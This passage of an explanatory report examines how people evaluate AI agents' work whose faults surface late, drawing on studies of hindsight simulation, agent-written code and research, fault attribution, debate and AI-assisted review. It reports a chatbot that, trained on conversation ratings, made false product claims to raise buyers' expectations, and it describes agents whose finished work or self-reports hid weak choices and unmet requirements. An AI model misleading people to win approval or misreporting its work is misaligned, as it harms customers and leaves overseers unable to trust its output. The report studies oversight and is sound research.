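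Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They questioned the chatbot, bought something or nothing, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Liang and colleagues also scored each person's decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

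| Chatbot's training | Rating after the conversation | Rating after the outcome | How well people did | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good after the conversation, but the first one's rating fell by more than a point once people knew the outcome. Its training had favoured whatever made customers expect a good purchase, including false claims about the products. A simulated outcome removes the advantage of raising customers' expectations, even when the simulation is imperfect, because that outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

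The shop was an easy case, because a single feature decided whether a product was suitable. Liang and colleagues write that work with many stages would need more elaborate simulations. They measured how hindsight changed the ratings and the chatbot, but not whether seeing outcomes made people better at judging the next conversation without seeing its outcome.

Expert judges can sometimes see problems that others miss when an agent delivers its work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to run the AI model, plus separate money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

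The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, so an evaluator who only checked that each stage was finished would have found little wrong. The problems were in their early choices. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours because of some basic positive results. The other tried a few ways of solving its problem and then argued that no solution of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

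These reviewers had spent months on the same questions and presumably knew which choices the conclusions depended on. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study shows that finished work can hide weak choices, but it covered only two papers, so it can't show how often this happens.

Most evaluators have much less time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the developers were making 3.1 times as many *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting) as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment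 fell from about 39% to 21%, as automated reviews took the place of human ones.

The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and fixes did not become unusually common in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. A fault that takes a month to appear would fall outside both periods.

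In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) examined 4,505 pull requests that AI agents had written and open-source projects had accepted. They found that 4.5% needed a fix within 30 days. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes as for human-written changes from the same projects and period.

An evaluator would have had little warning from the four signals the researchers measured at acceptance, which were nearly the same for changes that later needed a fix and changes that didn't. Within a single project, though, a pull request that took ten times as many separate edits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. The researchers didn't test whether telling reviewers this would help them.

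The same agent wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work, so the person who accepted a faulty change may never have heard about it. However, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure what happens to agents' code, describes a study in which people did about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files. Both findings can be true, because maintenance includes extending a program as well as repairing it. Neither figure shows whether the person who accepted the change learned of the fault.

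### A billing fault that takes a month to show

An invented example shows what a causal model would have to contain. A firm charges 50,000 customers 33.4 cents a day and sends invoices at the end of each month. On the last night of May, an AI agent moves the billing records to a new database. Early in the night, it reads a sample of old records in which every amount happens to be a whole number of cents, so it sets up the new database to store whole cents. It then copies the records and writes tests that compare each day's charges in the two databases to the nearest cent. All the tests pass, and the evaluator accepts the work in the morning.

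From then on, the new database stores 33 cents a day instead of 33.4. June's invoices should be $10.02 each but come to $9.90, and the firm loses $6,000. An evaluator who had spotted the missing 0.4 cents might have dismissed it, but the loss builds up day by day, like the water in the bathtub.

A causal model of this job would list the agent's decisions, what depends on each one, and where and when a fault would show.

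| Agent's decision | What depends on it | Where a fault would show | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records to copy | Every later step | A count of the records | The same night |
| Store whole cents | Every charge, and the tests themselves | Monthly invoices | After 30 days |
| Convert all times to one time zone | The date of each charge | Charges near midnight at the end of a month | After 30 days |
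| Delete the old database | Any attempt to go back | A failed recovery | Perhaps never |

The last column shows what the evaluator should check by other means. The agent's tests can catch a fault in the first decision, but faults in the second and third would show only when the firm prepares invoices. The evaluator could therefore produce May's invoices again from the new database and compare them with the ones the firm has already sent, which would reveal the gap of about 12 cents before anyone accepted the work. This applies the idea of hindsight simulation to the firm's own records, without relying on an AI model to guess the outcome.

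*PIVOT* (2026), a paper on improving AI agents, uses a similar structure to explain failures. It treats an agent's record as a graph of decisions, actions and intermediate conclusions, and traces a wrong answer back to the earliest decision where a different choice would plausibly have led to a right one. An evaluator at delivery has no wrong answer to start from, so they have to follow the graph forwards from each decision to the places where it could cause trouble.

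The billing table describes the work, so it would still be useful after a change of model. Daily charges add up to monthly invoices whichever agent moves the records. A description of how one agent tends to fail, however, could go out of date. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) raises this problem for programs that learn what successful runs look like from examples, which may become outdated as agents and tasks change.

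Somebody also has to write the table. If the agent wrote it, the agent might leave out the row about whole cents, because it had no sign that the sample was unrepresentative. A person who understands billing could write the table once and reuse it for later migrations, but that person's time may be what the firm hoped to save.

### Can people or programs find the step that went wrong?

After a fault appears, the evaluator needs to know which decision caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested three ways of using a language model to find out. The model could read the whole record at once, read it one step at a time, or decide which half contained the mistake and repeat the process on that half. Researchers have since built tests with longer records.

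Even trained people disagree about where mistakes are. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators marked the errors in agents' records and had to give specific reasons. Their agreement was 0.538, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people looked for the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps. The median first mistake came at step 14 or earlier in each of the three groups of runs for which the paper gives a figure, which means that much of the record came after it.

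The step that looks like the first mistake may not be what ruined the work. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by restarting a coding agent many times from different points in its failed runs and counting how often it succeeded. Suppose an agent normally solves a task in 60% of attempts. In one failed run, it still succeeds 60% of the time when restarted after step 5, but only 20% after step 6 and never after step 20. Step 6 caused most of the drop in its chance of success, even if the first error message appeared at step 18.

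The researchers measured 47 failed runs in this way and asked four AI models to name the first mistake in each. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. The researchers tested 95 of the steps the models had named and found no drop at 64 of them. The two newest models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

An annotator with a software engineering background examined 30 of the failed runs. The annotator correctly identified the most damaging step in two, chose a later step in 18 and an earlier one in three, and found no mistake in seven. One person can't represent all evaluators, but people who build causal models from hindsight may well also blame a step that came after the most damaging one.

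The most damaging step usually came early, a little more than a quarter of the way through the typical run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. Four-fifths of these steps looked harmless because the agent only read something, as the billing agent did when it looked at the sample. The AI models tended to pick later edits, where the wrong idea became visible in the code.

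Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting the agent once its chances of success had fallen well below those of a fresh attempt would raise its success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step an AI model had named would instead lower the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, so a wrong causal model could be worse than none.

A drawback for evaluators, however, is that the method took an average of 331 restarts to analyse one run, and each restart needed a test that immediately showed whether the agent had succeeded. In the billing example, nobody has such a test until somebody thinks to check the invoices. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances of success fell over several steps, and no single step was responsible for half of the loss. A diagram that traces each failure to one decision would misdescribe those runs. All the runs came from one set of software-repair tasks, and a second,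 smaller model from the same family gave similar results.

Programs may become better at this search. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) tested them on logs of 50 failures, each typically about 286,000 tokens (pieces of words) long. A method that made Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model keep searching raised its score from 0.471 to 0.608, where 1 means finding every cause and naming no false ones. Letting it continue without the method raised the score only to 0.479. But people chose the correct answers by reading the logs, so a high score may partly mean that the model makes the same mistakes as people. Older models did much worse. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o never found the exact step in 143 real records, and always guessing the middle step scored higher.

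Some tools give people a picture of the agent's work. *XAgen* (2025) compared one such tool with raw logs and an existing monitoring program. Of the tool's three main features, people liked the flowchart best, and they said it made the workflow easier to understand. *DiLLS* (2026), a study of a tool that summarises agents' behaviour in layers, explains why such studies are hard to interpret. It had no correct diagnosis to compare people's answers with. The flowchart's popularity doesn't show that it's effective, since the baseball forecasters gave similar ratings to feedback that helped them and feedback that didn't.

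Another tool would let an evaluator test a suspected cause directly. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a program that lets people go back to a message in a failed run, change it and let the agents continue. An evaluator of the billing agent could tell it that some amounts contain fractions of a cent and see whether it sets up the database differently. This tests a cause in much the same way as Shen's restarts, but with one attempt instead of hundreds.

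### What the five remedies would have given the evaluator

The table below applies the five remedies to the billing migration. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from people in other tasks, and "partly tested" means people have used something similar to judge an AI system's output.

| Remedy | What the evaluator would have had | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining beforehand | The causal table, before looking at the work | Inferred from players of simulated firms |
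| Feedback about the task | Figures from past migrations on which decisions led to late faults | Inferred from baseball forecasts and simulated software projects |
| Decision aid | A trial run of May's invoices, shown before approval | Partly tested: seeing outcomes changed shoppers' ratings (Liang and colleagues) |
| Slower practice | Past migrations with known faults, and time to study them | Inferred from the water plant |
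| Debriefing | A review in July that traces the 12 cents back to the sample the agent read | Inferred from the simulated fishery |

Explaining the work beforehand may help this evaluator more than it helped Gary and Wood's players, who had to work out from their diagram how sales, prices and capacity would change over many quarters. The evaluator only has to read that a fault would show in the invoices, and then run some invoices. But the diagram did poorly in the laboratory, which is a reason to test the explanation first.

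To calculate figures from past migrations, a firm needs enough cases with known results, and one that moves its billing records once in ten years has none. It could borrow figures from other firms, but those would come from other databases and probably older agents.

The trial invoices would have been the most reliable way to catch this fault, but they would do nothing about the deleted database. An evaluator who only checks whether the invoices match may also never learn why they are a good test, and so may not think to run a trial payday when the next agent migrates the payroll.

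More time alone would probably not have helped, because an evaluator could have spent three times as long on the agent's tests and seen them pass every time. Practice on old migrations would be more useful. Evaluators could learn in a few minutes which faults appeared a month later. But the practice would take people away from current work, and reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied already had twice as many changes to review.

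A debriefing can only happen if someone tells the evaluator about the fault. If an agent repairs the database in July and nobody mentions it, the evaluator will still count the migration as a success. Even a debriefing might stop at the line of code that stores whole cents, because that is where the mistake becomes visible. The evaluator would then learn to check how databases store money. If the debriefer went back to the sample, the evaluator could learn to ask what the agent had assumed from the few records it read, which would also help with faults unrelated to rounding.

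## Does AI assistance make evaluators better, and does the gain last?

The evaluator could have asked a second AI system for help before accepting the billing migration. This help takes four main forms, and each is similar to a way of dealing with late results.

A *critique* is a list of possible faults, written by an AI model. A critique of the migration might include the fact that the new database can't store fractions of a cent. Like feedback about the task, it helps people see where to look, but it arrives before the result. In a *debate*, two models argue opposite sides, for example that the migration is safe and that it isn't, and the evaluator decides which is right. This resembles the part of a debriefing in which the debriefer challenges the shopkeeper's first explanation. A *summary* reduces the agent's record to a page, a chart or a checklist, much as a display shows a shopkeeper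 the goods on the way. A *forecast of consequences*, such as a trial run of the invoices, works like a calculator that shows what would follow from each order.

All four forms are also decision aids, so they may improve people's judgments without teaching them anything. Hindsight simulation gave raters a kind of forecast, and training on their ratings produced a better chatbot. Experiments on human judges have mostly tested the other three forms.

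### Critics and debaters up to 2024

OpenAI trained a model to find faults in AI-written code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and that it caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

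Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, reasoning that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results as mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text that they could not read in full. Later experiments found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without a hidden text, it did not consistently beat asking the judges directly.

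An evaluator who can open the agent's record but has no time to read its hundreds of steps is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the text.

### Two sides or one adviser

Two newer studies compared debate to advice from a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, which was right in about half the cases. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. Before and after three rounds of discussion with the AI, participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life.

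| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues show that a single adviser can mislead judges. In 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Advisers who argued for the right answer moved 75% of mistaken judges to it. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

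The gain from debate in Carro's experiment may be smaller than it looks. The researchers balanced people's beliefs so that about half would start out wrong, but the debate group's starting accuracy was well below 50%. If that low start was partly bad luck, some of the gain would have happened without debate.

Carro and colleagues also calculated what would happen if several judges voted after reading a debate. The share of correct decisions rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, a larger gain than single judges made. Letting judges discuss the question with each other after the debate added nothing. Of the people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right, but among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% were. A firm could use confidence ratings to decide which judgments need a further check.

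Both experiments used short factual claims, not the work of an agent. They also made the single adviser wrong half the time, while an evaluator usually deals with an agent that is right more often.

### When the model is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested the more realistic case, choosing questions that a model answered correctly 75% of the time. They told people that the model was usually, but not always, correct. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so few people could rely on what they already knew.

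In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They got 55% right alone and 71% right after talking to the model, which was reliably worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave. Half of them had first read arguments for both possible answers, a kind of one-round debate. This made no reliable difference overall, but when the model was wrong, the people who had read both arguments did better. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

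In their second study, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online. Everybody saw the model's answer, and half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The people with the list got 73% right and the others 74%. Ten people who had no AI help also got 73% right. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead to useful research.

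After doing research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. An evaluator who checks that the billing agent copied every record could make the same mistake, because a correct count doesn't reveal the missing fractions of a cent.

These results also cast doubt on a success from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The people who did well may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy helps less as models come to know more of what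 people know.

Recchia's experiments used models from 2023. A current model might write a better list of points to check, but it would also be right more often, so people would find it harder to improve on its answers.

### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tried to keep the help AI gives people while removing false trust in it. People checked whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people.

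They then tested nine kinds of help on those hard sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 people. Individuals working alone got 69.3% right. Only one kind of help made a reliable difference. People who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, got 73.3% right.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI was right explains why. When it was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict scored up to 86%, against 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did reliably worse than people without help. People who saw only the evidence gained less when the AI was right, scoring 79.3%, but did no worse than people without help when it was wrong. Seeing two opposing cases neither helped nor harmed people.

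The gain from evidence could be due to chance, because even if none of the nine kinds of help worked, at least one would look this good in roughly one such experiment in five. In a later round, the researchers combined the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of people who saw the evidence, and reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But they had collected the unaided votes earlier, before many participants had practised, so practice may account for some of the difference.

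An AI's verdict can make reviewers more accurate. American courts decide millions of cases in which the defendant never responds, and staff must check that each file meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave expert reviewers AI recommendations that cited passages in the file. Where a requirement called for a long search through documents, reviewers made up to 62% fewer errors and saved up to 34% of their time, depending on the requirement.

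The court reviewers could follow a citation and see whether the passage supported the recommendation. An evaluator could also use citations to check where an agent changed a date or deleted a file. But a citation can't point to something the agent never considered, such as fractions of a cent, which appear nowhere in the billing agent's record.

### Summaries of an agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to an evaluator's job. Its three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, used an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

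In the first, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent estimated a child's price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of finished work. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they had a text with links to screenshots, and 65% when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so this ranking is uncertain. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the steps. XAgen's users liked its flowchart best, whereas people in this study ranked theirs last.

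In the third study, the researchers attached the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant steps. People judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with this version and 72.9% with the ordinary record.

| 48 answers in each condition | Ordinary record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
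| Seconds taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |

The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. People with the checklist caught no more wrong answers than people with the ordinary record. The checklist's small advantage came from two correct answers that people with the ordinary record rejected. People with the checklist were faster, but also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

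The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick. For the billing job, such a checklist would have had a tick beside "amounts match", because the agent's tests had compared whole cents.

A better display can help people find information in a record. With *AgentGUI* (2026), a tool for viewing the work of long-running agents, eight people answered 93% of questions about what an agent had done, compared with 80% with an existing viewer. But an evaluator also has to notice what the agent did wrong, and the questions didn't cover that.

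In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a model helped people find errors in failed searches by AI agents. The records averaged 73 messages, so the model first proposed the passages most likely to contain the mistake. Human annotators then checked each proposal and could move or reject it. Only one annotator worked on each record, so the results can't show whether a second person without the proposals would have chosen the same step. The model had also seen the correct answer, which an evaluator of new work doesn't have.

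### What people can do afterwards

None of these studies took the help away from a group of evaluators and compared them with people who had never had it. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing transfer. Some of their participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject, and 58.4% of them were right, compared with 57.6% of those who answered the debated question. The researchers conclude that the benefit carried over, but 58.4% was not reliably better than guessing, and the real difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

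Jain and colleagues followed a pool of fact-checkers over several rounds. People without help got 75.1% of all the sentences right in the first round and 82.7% in the last. By then, seeing the AI's evidence no longer helped with the hard sentences, and people did reliably worse when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence than when they had no help. The fact-checkers seem to have learned from practice, though the better ones may also have been more likely to return. Some had worked with AI help between the first and last rounds and others had not, so we can't tell from these rounds what the help itself taught them.

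The clearest warning about lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found that only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on colonoscopy, had directly measured doctors' skill after they had used AI.

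That study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI, or about one fewer patient in every 17.

The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, if the centres began to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have growths, the doctors would have found fewer in the remaining patients without losing any skill. The drop remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded.

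AI assistance may affect trainees differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it. Their study looked back at the work of only six doctors, so it can't settle the question either.

### A chatbot for mathematics homework

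*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test with a proper comparison group. The trial took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, according to a PsyPost news report, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and others had no AI.

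According to the abstract reproduced in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students with a plain chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than those without AI, and students with a tutoring version scored 127% higher. After the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the plain one scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The tutoring version essentially removed this harm.

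The assistant's design therefore greatly affected how much harm it did. But even the tutoring version, which more than doubled scores during practice, left students about where they would have been without it. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Bastani's university.

These were teenagers learning mathematics from a 2023 model, whereas evaluators are usually adults who already have some skill. But the pattern also appears outside schools. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with help on request, and then without help again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. Since people chose whether to ask, those who struggled may have asked more, although the first phase measured what each person could do beforehand.

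*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments, finds that AI help repeatedly raises immediate performance while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending on how the help is designed. It also warns that records of AI use measure how much people produce with AI but not whether they are learning. A software firm that only counts the changes its reviewers approve each week could miss a decline in their judgment.

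In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised programming on a website that did not prevent the use of AI, and checked which of them qualified for two programming contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that people who use AI to support their practice qualify, while those who use it to replace practice do not. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI and still differ in what they can do without it.

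### Does lost skill matter if the assistant never leaves?

A firm might reply that its evaluators will always have an assistant, just as the shopkeeper can keep using an ordering rule. If an evaluator and an assistant together catch more faults than the evaluator ever could alone, the firm gains even if the evaluator's skill declines.

The argument holds as long as the assistant catches the faults that matter. The evaluator's skill matters most where the assistant fails, and the assistant is most likely to miss the agent's faults if both are built on the same model. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 faults and the evaluator checks everything the assistant has passed. Suppose also that a skilled evaluator catches half of the remaining faults, and one who has lost skill catches a fifth.

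| Assistant | Faults it misses | Faults left by a skilled evaluator | Faults left after skill is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes different mistakes from the agent | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Shares many of the agent's blind spots | 60 | 30 | 48 |

An evaluator who loses skill lets through 6 more faults with the first assistant and 18 more with the second. The real increases may be larger, because an evaluator who trusts the assistant may not examine what it has passed.

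An agent's blind spot can pass to an evaluator, as with Grunde-McLaughlin's checklist, where an item the agent wrongly judged finished received a tick. Recchia's list of points to check came from the model whose answers people were checking, and it did not help them. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system scrutinised its own critique of a research paper, and the results suggested that it may favour its own work.

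They also gave the same AI critique to four human reviewers, who rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With so few people, the closer agreement could be chance, but the shared critique may have made the four reviewers' opinions more alike. If so, a vote among evaluators who use the same assistant is worth less than the votes in Carro's experiment, where each judge decided independently.

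Using a different model may help. In another of Carro's experiments, panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. When all seven were copies of one model, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% during the discussion, a change that could be chance. When the judges came from five models and had different personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. For a similar reason, *SearchAuditor* used one model to propose errors and different models for the programs it tested.

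A different model can still share a mistake if it works from the same evidence. An assistant that read the billing agent's sample of old records would also find only whole cents, whichever company built it. A comparison with the invoices the firm had already sent would expose the fault, because the agent did not help produce them.
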